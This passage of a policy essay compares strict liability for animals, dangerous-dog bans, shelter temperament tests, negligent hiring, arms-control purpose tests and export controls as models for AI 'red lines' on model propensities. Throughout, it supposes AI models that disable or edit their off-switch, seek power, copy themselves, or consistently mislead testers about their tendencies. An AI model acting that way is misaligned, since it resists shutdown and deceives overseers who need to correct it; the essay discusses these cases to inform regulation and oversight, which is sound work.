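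The statute seems to confuse a disposition with its manifestation. Horses bolt only in particular circumstances, but their disposition to bolt when terrified is normal at all times. The majority's reading makes sense if "characteristics" means behaviour, while Lord Scott's is more natural if the word means dispositions. A red line against models that "exhibit" a tendency could produce the same dispute.

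Critics say the majority's reading covers almost everything, since an animal that hurts someone has nearly always done something its species does in some situation. Yet, oddly, it does not make a keeper strictly liable when a cow trips and crushes a walker, because her weight is normal for cows at all times. In *Turnbull v Warrener* (2012), a horse wearing an unfamiliar bridle without a bit galloped off and threw its rider. According to the evidence, fewer than 1 percent of horses react that way to such a bridle, and two of the three judges doubted that anything so rare could be a characteristic. A regulator could not dismiss a behaviour as too rare in a model that runs millions of times a day.

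After *Mirvahedy*, an MP tried to narrow the subsection through a bill (Hansard, 2008), but neither the bill nor a government consultation in 2009 changed the law.

The American rule is closer to Lord Scott's. Under the American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Torts, which many courts follow, the keeper of a tame animal is strictly liable if he knows or has reason to know that it has dangerous tendencies abnormal for its category, and those tendencies cause the harm. Bulls are more dangerous than cows, but an ordinary bull is not abnormal, so its keeper is liable only for carelessness. Mirvahedy would probably have lost in most American courts. Lawyers often call the American rule the "one-bite rule", which is misleading, because an owner who has seen his dog lunge at visitors may already know enough to be strictly liable. Many states have also passed statutes that make dog owners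 pay for the first bite.

### What the keeper has to know

English law requires actual knowledge, although knowledge about the species can be enough. In *Welsh v Stokes* (2007), a docile horse reared for the first time and fell on its rider. The keepers were liable because they were experienced enough to know that horses can rear. In *McKenny v Foster* (2008), a cow upset at losing her calf climbed a high gate, jumped a 12-foot cattle grid and caused a fatal crash. The farmer was not liable because he did not know that she, or any cow, could do that.

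Lord Scott pointed out that a keeper who knows nothing about horses is better off under this rule than an expert. Applied to AI, the rule would favour a developer that had never tested its model over one that had tested thoroughly and found a problem. It would also excuse a developer when its model did something unprecedented, which is when the public most needs protection.

The rule for tigers avoids both problems because the keeper's knowledge is irrelevant. *The House of Lords and the Animals Act* (2003), a commentary on *Mirvahedy*, suggests that strict liability is fair when keepers can control a risk much better than its potential victims, as with exotic animals that the public knows little about. On this reasoning, a new AI model is more like a tiger than a horse. People have had thousands of years to learn how frightened horses behave, but a developer usually knows far more about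 its new model than anyone the model might harm.

### Banning a type or judging the dog

Liability gives keepers a reason to be careful, but it arises only after someone has been hurt. The UK's *Dangerous Dogs Act 1991* was meant to prevent attacks, and it uses two quite different techniques.

Section 1 of the Dangerous Dogs Act 1991 bans dogs by type. According to the legal article *Dangerous Dogs Act 1991* (2024), the home secretary took the bill through the Commons in one day after a series of attacks, arguing that certain dogs are inherently dangerous. The ban first covered four types, including the pit bull terrier. Ministers added the XL Bully at the end of 2023, and since February 2024 it has been an offence in England and Wales to keep one without an exemption.

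The law identifies an XL Bully by its appearance. ADCH's *Official definition of an XL Bully dog for enforcement officers* (2023) explains that a dog may count as one, whatever its breed name or DNA, if it reaches a minimum height and has a substantial number of the listed physical features. Defra's *Coverage of XL Bully definition* (2023) defends the ban as necessary to reduce the risk to the public, and leaves owners to work out whether their dog may be covered. They can do this with a tape measure and photographs, before the dog has hurt anyone. But appearance is only a proxy for behaviour, so the ban covers placid dogs and misses savage ones of other types. Two British veterinary associations, BVA and BSAVA (2023), want Parliament to repeal section 1 and regulate by "deed-not-breed".

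Other parts of the Act depend on the individual dog. An owner commits an offence if a dog of any type is dangerously out of control. A court can also spare a banned dog that is not a danger to the public, on conditions such as a muzzle and lead outdoors. The UK Parliament's *Anti-social Behaviour, Crime and Policing Act 2014* requires the court to consider the dog's temperament, its past behaviour and whether its owner is a fit and proper person. According to 1MCB's *30 years of the Dangerous Dogs Act*, a barristers' commentary, this means an otherwise safe dog can count as dangerous because of who owns it. The owner has the burden of proof on both whether the dog is a banned type and whether it is dangerous.

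For banned types, the Act combines the two techniques. A dog's type creates a presumption of danger, which the owner can rebut with evidence about that dog. An AI rule could likewise presume that every model above some level of capability is unsafe until its developer shows otherwise. This is fair only if the evidence required of the developer is reliable, and people have long argued about whether the evidence used for dogs is.

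### Whether dog tests predict bites

Many animal shelters test dogs before offering them for adoption. Staff may take away a dog's food with a fake hand, or bring in a doll that stands in for a child, to see whether the dog growls or bites. Some shelters put down dogs that fail.

Patronek and Bradley (2016) argued in *No better than flipping a coin* that these tests cannot work well enough to justify such decisions. Nobody had properly measured the tests' accuracy in shelters, so Patronek and Bradley used figures from Fazel's 2012 review of scales for predicting human violence and crime, and added a very optimistic case. They assumed that 16 percent of shelter dogs would growl, snap or bite in a way that caused concern in a new home. For 100 dogs, the results are roughly as follows:

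| Problem dogs the test flags | Safe dogs the test passes | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flagged dogs that would be a problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92% | 36% | 15 | 54 | 22% |
| 41% | 80% | 7 | 17 | 28% |
| 85% | 85% | 14 | 13 | 52% |

The figures are worse for actual bites. If 9 percent of dogs bite someone in a year, only about 12 percent of the dogs that the test in the top row flags would bite someone in that time. For bites that send the victim to a doctor, the figure is about 2 percent.

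The paper's title understates how well the tests work. If a shelter chose dogs by tossing a coin, only 16 percent of them would be a problem, so a test that reaches 52 percent is more than three times as good. But 52 percent is still far too low to justify killing a dog, since about half of those put down would have been fine.

The few studies of real dogs give mixed results. Planta and De Meester (2007) tested 330 pet dogs, more than a quarter of which had already bitten someone, and asked their owners how the dogs behaved over the following year. On one scoring rule, the test flagged 67 percent of the dogs that were later aggressive and passed 95 percent of the others. If it did as well in a shelter where 16 percent of dogs were a problem, about 72 percent of its flags would be correct, well above Patronek and Bradley's optimistic case. However, these dogs lived with their owners, and a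 frightened shelter dog may behave quite differently. Christensen and colleagues (2007) followed shelter dogs that had passed a test and found that 41 percent lunged, growled, snapped or bit within 13 months of adoption. The shelter had put down the dogs that failed, so nobody could learn how they would have behaved.

Kate Mornement, an Australian researcher, tested 48 shelter dogs with a 12-part assessment designed by experts, and Maddie's Fund (2016), an American animal charity, reported that even this assessment was unreliable. When Patronek and Bradley's paper caused an uproar later that year, Maddie's Fund (2016) replied that the paper did not really tell shelters to stop assessing dogs. Patronek and Bradley wanted shelters to drop the formal tests but keep taking histories from previous owners and watching dogs on walks and at play. According to AVMA's *In Short* (2019), a 2019 follow-up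 found that no shelter test met accepted scientific criteria, and called for a moratorium on using the tests as the sole basis for deciding a dog's fate. The National Canine Research Council, which employed Bradley and paid Patronek as a consultant, describes the follow-up as covering every study that had claimed these tests were valid, reliable or predictive. Those financial ties are a reason for some caution, though anyone can check the arithmetic.

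Testers of AI models face the same gap between behavior in a test and behavior in ordinary use. They can also make the mistake of letting any single failure decide the result. Suppose a dog test has 16 parts, each part wrongly fails 5 percent of safe dogs, and the errors are independent. If one failure is enough to condemn a dog, about 56 percent of safe dogs (1 − 0.95^16) will be condemned. A long series of AI scenarios scored this way would have the same flaw, unless each failure were serious and repeatable enough to matter by itself.

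### Employers who should have found out

An employer is usually liable for wrongs that an employee commits in the course of the job, whether or not the employee was prone to them. But a violent assault often falls outside the job. In America, the victim may then sue the employer for its own carelessness in hiring the attacker or keeping him on.

In *Ponticas v. K.M.S. Investments* (1983), a Minnesota landlord hired a man with a record of violent crime to manage an apartment building and gave him a passkey. He used it to enter a tenant's home and rape her. The state's supreme court upheld a verdict against the landlord, holding that employers answer for "known propensities, or propensities which should have been discovered by reasonable investigation". How much they must investigate depends on the job, so hiring someone who will hold the keys to people's homes calls for more checking than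 hiring someone to mow the lawn.

Negligent retention concerns what an employer learns after hiring someone. Honeywell, an American manufacturer, rehired a man who had been in prison for killing a co-worker. He then harassed and threatened colleagues, and eventually shot one of them dead. In *Yunker v. Honeywell* (1993), a Minnesota appeals court rejected the claim that the company should not have hired him for a maintenance job, but let the claim that it should not have kept him after the harassment and threats go forward.

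These rules suit AI better than the English rule on horses does. An agent that can edit its own stop script resembles the manager with the passkey, so its developer should have to test it more thoroughly than a model that only drafts letters. Incident reports after release would matter the way the threats at Honeywell did. The standards differ most clearly for a developer that has never tested its model.

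| What the responsible party must have known | Where the standard applies | Result for a developer that never tested |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Tigers | Liable |
| The tendency itself | Horses and dogs in England | Not liable, unless it knew that models of this kind have the tendency |
| Facts that pointed to the tendency | Tame animals in America | Liable if, for example, users' complaints pointed to it |
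| What a reasonable investigation would have found | Negligent hiring | Liable if a reasonable test would have found it |

### Products and risky agents

A product liability claim can succeed without proof of a tendency. To show that a power saw has a defective design, an American claimant usually has to prove that a reasonable alternative, such as a blade guard, would have reduced a foreseeable risk at acceptable cost. She doesn't have to show how often the saw cuts people. Similarly, if an AI model disabled its off-switch and someone was hurt, a claimant could argue that the developer should have put the switch out of the model's reach, without having to prove what the model is inclined to do. This approach is less helpful when the proposed alternative is a different way of training the model, because it may be impossible to tell how the retrained model would have behaved.

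Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, build on this branch of law. They argue that AI programs act on people's behalf and create risks but lack intentions, so a law that requires intent might let everyone involved escape liability. They think courts should ask whether the people who design, train, host and use the programs took reasonable care, or met a higher standard where one already applies. In their view, replacing an employee with a program should not reduce the care a company owes its customers. They would have courts ascribe intent to the program where a legal rule can't do without it.

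Ayres and Balkin's main argument is that the law considers a defendant's state of mind to protect liberty, which a program does not have. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court required proof that a man prosecuted for online threats had some awareness of how threatening his messages were, because otherwise people might be afraid to say lawful things. A program does not censor itself out of fear of prosecution, so they conclude that the law can judge it by an objective standard with no loss of liberty. For a chatbot that invents crimes and attributes them to a real person, they would ask whether its designers chose training material carefully, tested the model, filtered its output, warned users and fixed problems as they appeared.

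This seems right about compensation, but there are several objections to making it the whole law of AI. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) cites experiments in which AI agents persisted in goals and developed their own strategies, and it would treat some AI conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes, without making AI a legal person. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should design agents that obey the law themselves. This requires an agent to be disposed to obey, which reasonable care by its owner does not guarantee.

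Ayres and Balkin also assume that there is always a human to sue. Shruti Rajagopalan, in a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), notes that corporations, Hindu idols and rivers with legal personality have all acted through human officeholders whom the law can find, question and replace. An AI agent sometimes has no identifiable human in that position. Chiappetta and Mahari warn that even an identifiable human may be formally responsible for a system he or she can no longer predict or control.

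The more basic difficulty is that reasonable care involves weighing risks against costs, while a red line is supposed to hold without such weighing. Under a negligence standard, a developer that did everything reasonable and still produced a model that sabotages its off-switch might owe nothing. Liability also comes after the harm, and the damages from a large enough disaster would exceed what any company could pay. Ayres and Balkin's approach is better suited to deciding who pays for an accident than which models nobody should run.

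### Where the animal comparison fails

A developer has made its model and shapes the model's tendencies through training, while a dog's owner can only train or restrain an animal he did not make. Chiappetta and Mahari add that design choices about memory, planning depth and access to tools affect how persistently a system pursues goals. The developer's role in shaping these tendencies weakens the case for a knowledge requirement. The old rule excused the owner of a placid dog because he had no warning that it was dangerous, but a developer can test its model in thousands of situations before anyone else uses it. The developer therefore has a duty to look even for tendencies it never intended.

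The comparison with animals is weaker still because AI models are copied. An incident in one copy is evidence about the others, so it puts the developer on notice about all of them. The developer then can't claim the ignorance that can excuse an owner for a dog's first bite. Copying also removes much of the conflict between banning a type and judging an individual. Two XL Bullies may have opposite temperaments, but two copies of one model version with the same instructions and tools have the same tendencies, so testing one copy assesses the type.

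That holds only while the copies stay the same. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it or remove its safeguards, much as a new owner can make a good dog dangerous. Under the Animals Act, an animal can have several keepers at once, including its owner and whoever possesses it, but someone who sells a dog and hands it over normally stops being its keeper. A developer that releases a model's weights keeps its own copy and cannot take the others back. If release ended its responsibility, a developer could avoid answering for a dangerous tendency by giving the model to everyone.

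## Purpose tests in arms control and export control

Chlorine killed soldiers in the First World War, but it also makes tap water safe to drink, so a government can't ban it the way it can ban a type of dog, where people can keep other dogs instead. Several arms-control treaties instead forbid states to have such things for certain purposes. A purpose is about as hard to observe as a tendency, so diplomats and officials have had to work out which observable facts can serve as proxies for it.

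### The general purpose criterion

Under Article I of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, as reprinted by National Academies Press, states promise never to make, acquire or keep biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes, which include preventing disease and protecting people from attack. They also give up weapons and equipment designed to use such agents for hostile purposes. The treaty thus bans a whole class of material except where it serves permitted purposes, a technique lawyers call the general purpose criterion. Because the treaty has no list of forbidden germs, it would cover a germ engineered next year without an amendment. The treaty has 189 member states, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA).

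Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 uses the same technique. The text published by the OPCW, which enforces the treaty, counts a toxic chemical as a weapon unless a state intends it for a permitted purpose and "the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, protection against chemical attack and riot control by police. The treaty's three lists of chemicals, called schedules, mainly determine what states must declare and what inspectors visit. WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025) explains that a chemical intended for weapons is a chemical weapon even if it is on no list. Chlorine, for example, is not listed, but it was a chemical weapon when Syrian forces dropped cylinders of it on towns.

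The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a government hold toxic chemicals for purposes such as research, but only in "types and quantities" consistent with those purposes. Inspectors can't observe what a government intends, so they work out what types and amounts its stated purpose would require and compare them with what it holds. A stock far too large for research is a breach even if the government sincerely means to use it for research.

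A small stock doesn't prove innocence, however. The attackers who put a nerve agent on a door handle in Salisbury in 2018 needed only a tiny amount. In addition to the purpose test, the treaty also limits how much of the most dangerous chemicals a state may hold to one tonne in total, even for permitted purposes.

### The same toxin in two buildings

Botulinum toxin is one of the most poisonous substances known, and laboratories that make a vaccine against it must produce some. They treat the toxin until it is harmless but can still provoke an immune response. Suppose one laboratory uses two grams a year, keeps three grams in a locked freezer, and records the toxin it uses and the vaccine doses it makes. Suppose also that a storage site elsewhere in the country holds 30 kilograms of the toxin in steel tanks, and no vaccine plant has ever ordered any.

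The two stocks are chemically identical and would have the same effect on anyone exposed to them, so a test of the toxin's own dispositions could not tell them apart. But 30 kilograms would supply the laboratory for 15,000 years, so making vaccine can't explain a stock that large. The treaties also mention types because the toxin's form matters too. If the government had dried it into a powder fine enough to inhale, making an injected vaccine would not explain that either.

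The comparison is less decisive when the excess is modest. If the laboratory held 40 grams, its director might say that the government wanted a reserve in case of war, and inspectors would have to decide whether twenty years' supply was reasonable. The treaties give no figure for the size of a reasonable reserve.

UN inspectors made a similar comparison in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient mixture in which laboratories grow bacteria, and said it was for hospitals. Iraqi hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year, so this was nearly two centuries' supply, and it had come in containers far larger than hospitals buy. In 1995 Iraq admitted to a biological weapons programme that had made about 19,000 litres of concentrated botulinum toxin. The inspectors were working under the ceasefire terms. The Biological Weapons Convention has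 no inspectorate of its own, so usually nobody applies its criterion.

Quantity is also a weaker guide when the material can reproduce. A stored toxin doesn't multiply, but a vial of bacteria can fill a tank within days. AI models are more like the bacteria, since anyone with one copy and enough computers can run thousands of copies.

### What counts as manufacturing a bomb

Article II of the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids states without nuclear weapons to "manufacture or otherwise acquire" them, but the treaty doesn't define "manufacture". If the word covered only final assembly, a state could lawfully make every part of a bomb as long as it didn't finish putting them together. But a definition that covered everything that helps to make a bomb would forbid uranium enrichment, which also produces reactor fuel, and Article IV recognises a right to peaceful nuclear energy. *Ambiguity Defines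 the NPT* (Jonas, 2014) is a law review article about the meaning of "manufacture" in the treaty.

The best-known answer came from William Foster, the head of the U.S. arms control agency, when the Senate was considering the treaty in 1968. *Iran's Nuclear Program* (Kerr 2009) reprints his statement. Foster thought a complete definition was impossible, but he said that facts indicating that the purpose of an activity was to acquire a nuclear explosive "would tend to show non-compliance". His examples were building a prototype and making components "which could only have relevance" to such a device. Enriching uranium or stockpiling it for a peaceful programme would not in itself be a violation if the state accepted safeguards, the inspections and accounting that check whether nuclear material has been diverted to weapons. Safeguards would help to allay suspicion but would not settle whether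 an activity complied with the treaty.

These are now called the Foster criteria. They work well for a component with only one use, because the object is good evidence of the purpose, but are much less helpful for enrichment, which looks the same at first whether a state wants fuel or a bomb.

In 2005 the U.S. State Department tried to fill this gap with five warning signs: undeclared facilities, procurement through front companies, excessive security, a pattern of deceiving inspectors, and a programme that makes little sense for peaceful purposes but a lot of sense for weapons, such as producing heavy water in a country whose civil reactors don't use it. The department used these signs to conclude that Iran was violating Article II. Christopher Ford, who had worked on arms-control compliance at the department, defended the approach in *Dumbing-Down Iranian Compliance Analysis* (Ford, 2010).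 He accepted that assessing intent is a judgement call, since inspectors will rarely find a written order to build a bomb, but argued that publishing the signs lets outsiders check the judgement. He thought that without a purpose test, a state could develop almost everything it needed for a weapon as long as it did so under inspection.

In Arms Control Wonk's *What Does Article IV Mean?* (2008), the physicist James Acton read Foster as permitting nearly anything short of building a bomb, if it was under safeguards and had a peaceful intent, but added that intent is impossible to determine in practice. His claim about intent seems too strong, given what happened in Iraq. But most of the State Department's signs are ambiguous, because even a state with peaceful reactors has a reason to hide them and guard them heavily if it expects its enemies to bomb them.

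The department called the issues behind the Iran finding unresolved in its 2010 report and declared them resolved in its 2016 report. Ford suspected that policy was driving the assessment, and there was a precedent. In the 1990s American law automatically imposed sanctions on countries that exported certain missiles. U.S. intelligence learned that Chinese missile containers had reached Pakistan, and by Ford's account the Clinton administration avoided the toughest sanctions by saying it couldn't prove there were missiles inside. Clinton said that automatic sanctions put officials under enormous pressure to "fudge" the facts. An AI red line with automatic penalties would probably create the same pressure whenever the model was valuable to the government judging it.

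### The Iran file

In 2002 an Iranian exile group revealed nuclear sites that Iran had not declared. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which carries out safeguards inspections, confirmed some of this, and in 2005 its Board of Governors found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement for failing to report material and facilities. The agency had limited power to pursue the separate question of whether Iran had wanted a bomb. Its director general at the time, Mohamed ElBaradei, said that it had no mandate "to look for every computer study on weaponization". According to Arms Control Wonk (2014), experts still disagreed years later about how far the agency could investigate weapons work that involved no nuclear material.

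The agency nevertheless set out its suspicions in an annex to the IAEA (2011) report on Iran. The annex described work on fast-acting detonators that had few uses outside a nuclear weapon, and computer modelling that, according to BBC News' *UN nuclear agency IAEA*, the agency couldn't connect with anything except a nuclear explosive. Iran Watch's *Questions Remain in “Final” Report on Iran’s Alleged Weapons Work* lists 12 issues, including a plan to fit a new spherical payload to a missile. Each item was hard to explain by a peaceful purpose, which is the kind of evidence Foster had in mind. Iran disputed the authenticity of some of the documents and denied having done any weapons work.

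Four years later, the IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015) found that before the end of 2003 Iran had an organisation suitable for coordinating work relevant to a nuclear explosive. The agency judged, in a passage quoted in USIP's *UN Report on Iran's Past Nuclear Program*, that the work had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and the acquisition of some technical skills. It had no credible indications that Iran had done such work after 2009, or that it had diverted nuclear material to the work.

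The Board then closed the matter without deciding whether Iran had broken Article II. Iran Watch complained that on most of the 12 issues the agency had merely repeated its 2011 evidence, because Iran had disclosed so little. According to Arms Control Law's *My Iran Book Finally Done*, other specialists criticised how the agency had gathered its intelligence. Closing the file allowed that year's nuclear deal to go ahead, so governments had a reason not to press for an answer.

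*Kerr on the JCPOA* highlights a section of the deal that instead banned Iran from listed activities that could help it develop a nuclear explosive, including the use of certain computer models, detonation systems and neutron sources. Many of these also have civilian uses, but anyone who caught Iran running a banned model would not have had to prove why it was doing so. Iran therefore gave up some innocent research, which a state would normally accept only as part of a bargain.

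That bargain has since collapsed. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began exceeding the deal's limits in 2019. Inspectors also found uranium particles at three places that Iran had never declared, and Iran adequately explained only one of them. On 12 June 2025 the Board again found Iran in non-compliance, this time for failing to cooperate fully with the investigation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026). The Board added that the agency could not give an assurance that the programme was exclusively peaceful, which is a much weaker claim than a finding that it was for weapons. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined in later that month.

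Inspectors have not returned to the bombed sites. Nearly all other inspections in Iran stopped after a second round of American and Israeli attacks began on 28 February 2026. A few days later the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, said it had no evidence of a structured Iranian programme to make nuclear weapons (Congressional Research Service, *U.S. Military Operations Against Iran’s Missile and Nuclear Programs*).

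By November, Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium, some of it close to weapons grade, had been unaccounted for since the first attacks. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the only inspections in the latest quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant, and that four Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling". The IAEA did not know the location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared the day before the bombing began, according to *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (Reuters, 2026). Iran replied that it could not discuss monitoring while the American president was threatening to attack its nuclear facilities (Liechtenstein, 2026, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*).

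Both findings against Iran, 20 years apart, were about what it had failed to declare or explain. The Congressional Research Service still says it is unclear whether Iran has violated the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has no procedure for deciding. It is much easier to prove that a state has not accounted for its uranium than to prove what it wanted the uranium for. But a state's refusal to answer questions is poor evidence of its purpose, because it may be hiding either a bomb programme or likely targets of attack.

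Iran may also have had no settled purpose. American intelligence agencies judged for years that it could eventually build a weapon but had not decided to. A government in that position may want only the option of building one if its situation gets bad enough. That would be a disposition with a trigger condition, and it is hard to say whether a state with such a disposition already has the purpose of acquiring a bomb.

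### A mine that waits for a person

The Ottawa Convention of 1997 bans anti-personnel mines whatever the owner's purpose, except for a few that states may keep for training and research in mine clearance. Article 2 defines such a mine as one "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person" and that will injure or kill. The convention therefore bans a disposition built into a device, whose trigger condition is a person coming near and whose manifestation is the explosion. A mine in a warehouse is illegal although nobody has stepped on it, whether the army that owns it wants to defend a border or terrorise farmers. About 160 states belong to the treaty, though Finland, Poland and the Baltic states have recently left because of the threat from Russia.

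Whether a device is legal can depend on its fuse. The Mine Ban Treaty allows a Claymore, which sprays steel balls in one direction, if a soldier has to set it off by hand, because he decides whether to fire at the person in front of it. It bans the same device when a tripwire sets it off. A regulator would face the same question with an AI model that is safe only while a human has to approve its actions, and the treaty's approach suggests judging the model together with its controls.

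States have argued since the 1990s about anti-vehicle mines, which the convention does not ban. Many explode only under a weight much greater than a person's. Others have sensitive fuses, such as a tripwire or a tilt rod (a thin upright pole that sets off the mine when pushed over). The tilt rod is meant to be triggered by a tank, but a person walking through long grass can also trigger it.

The International Committee of the Red Cross, the International Campaign to Ban Landmines and many member states hold that any mine a person can set off just by walking into it is an anti-personnel mine, whatever its maker calls it. They read "designed" as referring to how the mine works. The drafting history gives this reading some support. A 1996 protocol had covered only mines "primarily designed" to be exploded by a person, and the Ottawa negotiators dropped "primarily", so it should not matter that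 a vehicle was the main target.

A smaller group of states, including the United Kingdom, has maintained that the convention doesn't cover anti-vehicle mines. They take "designed" to mean what the designer was trying to achieve. They can point to a sentence in Article 2 about mines designed to be detonated by a vehicle "as opposed to a person". Such mines remain legal even if they have an anti-handling device, which explodes when someone deliberately tampers with the mine. These states argue that if the negotiators accepted that a legal mine may sometimes kill a person, they can't have meant to ban every mine that does. The member states have never settled the dispute.

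The first reading seems better because it fits the change in wording and stops manufacturers from escaping the ban by relabelling their products. The exception for anti-handling devices is also narrower than the British argument needs, because it applies only when someone disturbs a mine on purpose. But a test based purely on what a mine does needs a threshold, which the treaty lacks. A person might set off almost any mine in freak circumstances, and nobody thinks this makes all mines illegal.

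### What an exporter has to know

Governments require companies to get a licence before exporting listed dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. A weapons programme can get round the list by ordering a pump slightly less powerful than the listed one. Catch-all clauses close this gap by requiring a licence for unlisted goods when the buyer intends a forbidden use.

Article 4 of EU Regulation 2021/821 covers goods that are or may be intended for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons or for missiles to deliver them. It also covers goods for military use in countries under an arms embargo, and parts for illegally exported military equipment. A company needs a licence if the authorities tell it that its goods may be intended for one of these uses. If the company is itself "aware" of such a use, it must tell the authorities, who decide whether to require a licence. Member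 states may also require one when the exporter has grounds for suspicion.

The American rules, in Part 744 of the Export Administration Regulations, impose similar controls but define knowledge more broadly. Knowledge includes awareness of a high probability that a circumstance exists or will occur, and officials may infer this awareness from a person's conscious disregard or wilful avoidance of the facts.

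| What the exporter has | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| A warning from the authorities | Needs a licence | Needs a licence |
| Actual knowledge of a forbidden use | Must notify the authorities, who decide | Needs a licence |
| Awareness that a forbidden use is highly probable | Article 4 doesn't say | Counts as knowledge |
| Grounds for suspicion | Depends on the member state | Must investigate before shipping |

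American officials publish a list of "red flags" to help companies spot suspicious orders. One is a product that doesn't fit the buyer's business, such as sophisticated computers for a small bakery. The list also includes customers who won't say what the goods are for and customers who turn down the usual installation and training. Like the State Department's warning signs, these flags point to a mismatch between a purchase and its stated purpose. They can be looser than a treaty test because the consequence is milder. An exporter who sees a red flag has to ask questions, and can ship the goods if the answers are good.

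Under the English rule on horses, a keeper may be better off knowing less. The American definition of knowledge addresses this problem, because an exporter who tells his sales staff not to ask about end use creates evidence against himself. The drawback is that a nervous company may refuse every order from some countries rather than investigate each one.

The U.S. Commerce Department has applied these clauses to AI. In May 2025 it warned that companies may need a licence to supply advanced chips if they know the buyer will use them to train AI models for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence in certain countries, including China. The restriction depends on what somebody intends to do with the model, much as it does for chlorine under the treaties.

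### Tendencies that nobody intended

People choose a purpose and can change it without changing the equipment. A government that has been enriching uranium for reactors can decide to continue to weapons grade with the same centrifuges. A device's tendency stays the same when its owner changes his mind, and it may be one that nobody wanted. Inspectors infer a purpose from how well a state's equipment fits its explanations, whereas engineers find a tendency by recreating the trigger condition and watching what happens.

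Suppose a company trains a model to do office work and, without anyone intending it, the model tends to disable its off-switch. The general purpose criterion would not cover the model, because the company and its government have only peaceful purposes. The Foster criteria would not cover it either, because with no plan to hide, nobody has set up front companies or lied to inspectors.

A regulator could still use part of the general purpose criterion by asking whether a model's stated purpose justifies its access, just as inspectors asked whether Iraq's hospitals needed 39 tonnes of growth medium. A model that drafts letters doesn't need to edit its own stop script. If the company removes that permission, the model loses the opportunity to act on any tendency to edit the script, even one nobody has discovered. This helps less with a model that maintains the servers, because it may need the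 access that makes it dangerous.

The Ottawa Convention's mine ban is the closest model for a red line on propensity, but only on the Red Cross's reading, in which "designed to" refers to what the mine does. If the phrase refers to what the designer wanted, an AI rule with the same wording would miss a tendency that emerged by accident in training, as well as one that a developer wanted but can plausibly deny wanting. An AI rule should therefore leave out the word "designed" and describe what the system does and under what conditions. It would also need the threshold that the Convention lacks.

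The exception for anti-handling devices shows that a rule can also distinguish between triggers. An AI rule could allow behaviour that appears only when someone deliberately attacks the model. This would be riskier for AI than for mines because hostile users interact with a popular model every day, whereas few people tamper with an anti-vehicle mine.

Catch-all clauses are suited to rules for the developer rather than the model. Such a rule could require a developer that knows of the tendency, or is aware that it is highly probable, to notify a regulator and wait for permission before releasing the model. The American definition of knowledge would also cover a developer that cancelled a test because it feared the result, but not one that had no reason to suspect the tendency, even though its model would be just as dangerous.

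## What AI rules and red-line proposals say about model tendencies

Hardly any of the AI rules and proposed red lines written by scientists, campaigners and legislators forbid a tendency. Most restrict how people use AI, what a system can do, or what it does. The wording is often loose, so it helps to sort each clause by what a regulator would have to prove. For a rule on use, she must show what somebody did with the system. For a rule on acts, she must show that an incident occurred, and for a rule on capability, that the system succeeded in a test. Only a rule on propensity would require her to show how often the system behaves in the forbidden way.

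### The Beijing statement, line by line

In March 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between leading Chinese and Western scientists, proposed five red lines in its *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The red lines differ in their wording and in the kind of thing they forbid.

| Red line | What an AI system should not do or be | Type |
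|---|---|---|
| Self-copying and self-improvement | "Able to copy or improve itself" without human approval and help | Capability |
| Power seeking | "Take actions to unduly increase its power and influence" | Act |
| Weapons | Substantially increase people's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions | Effect on what people can do |
| Cyberattacks | "Able to autonomously execute cyberattacks" that cause serious losses | Capability |
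| Deception | Able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about its "likelihood or capability" to cross the other lines | Capability to hide a propensity or a capability |

The weapons line is slightly muddled, because those conventions bind states, so a model cannot violate them. It presumably means that a model should not help anyone do what the conventions forbid.

The only reference to propensity is the word "likelihood" in the deception line, which forbids the ability to hide a likelihood, whatever that likelihood is. A model with excellent tendencies would therefore breach the line if it could consistently fool its testers about them. A model that openly grabbed power in half of its runs would not, though it would breach the power-seeking line the first time it did so.

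The scientists also want developers to demonstrate that their systems will not cross the lines, through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. For the capability lines, a developer could show that its model can't copy itself or carry out a serious cyberattack. For power seeking, it would have to predict what the model will do when it has the chance. That prediction is a claim about propensity, even though the line itself leaves propensity out.

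### "Behaviours" that turn out to be capabilities

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign launched in September 2025, asks governments to agree on "clear and verifiable" red lines by the end of 2026, with robust enforcement. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award. The call names no specific line. The organisers say they do not endorse any particular one, but they give examples, divided into AI uses and AI behaviours.

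The examples of prohibited uses are mostly straightforward, such as handing nuclear launch decisions to an AI system or using AI for social scoring. The examples of prohibited behaviours are less straightforward, because the organisers explain "behaviors" as "what the AI systems can do", which defines a capability. Two of the four behaviour examples follow that definition closely. They would ban the uncontrolled release of agents "capable of disrupting critical infrastructure" and systems capable of copying or significantly improving themselves without authorisation. None of the four refers to how often a system does anything.

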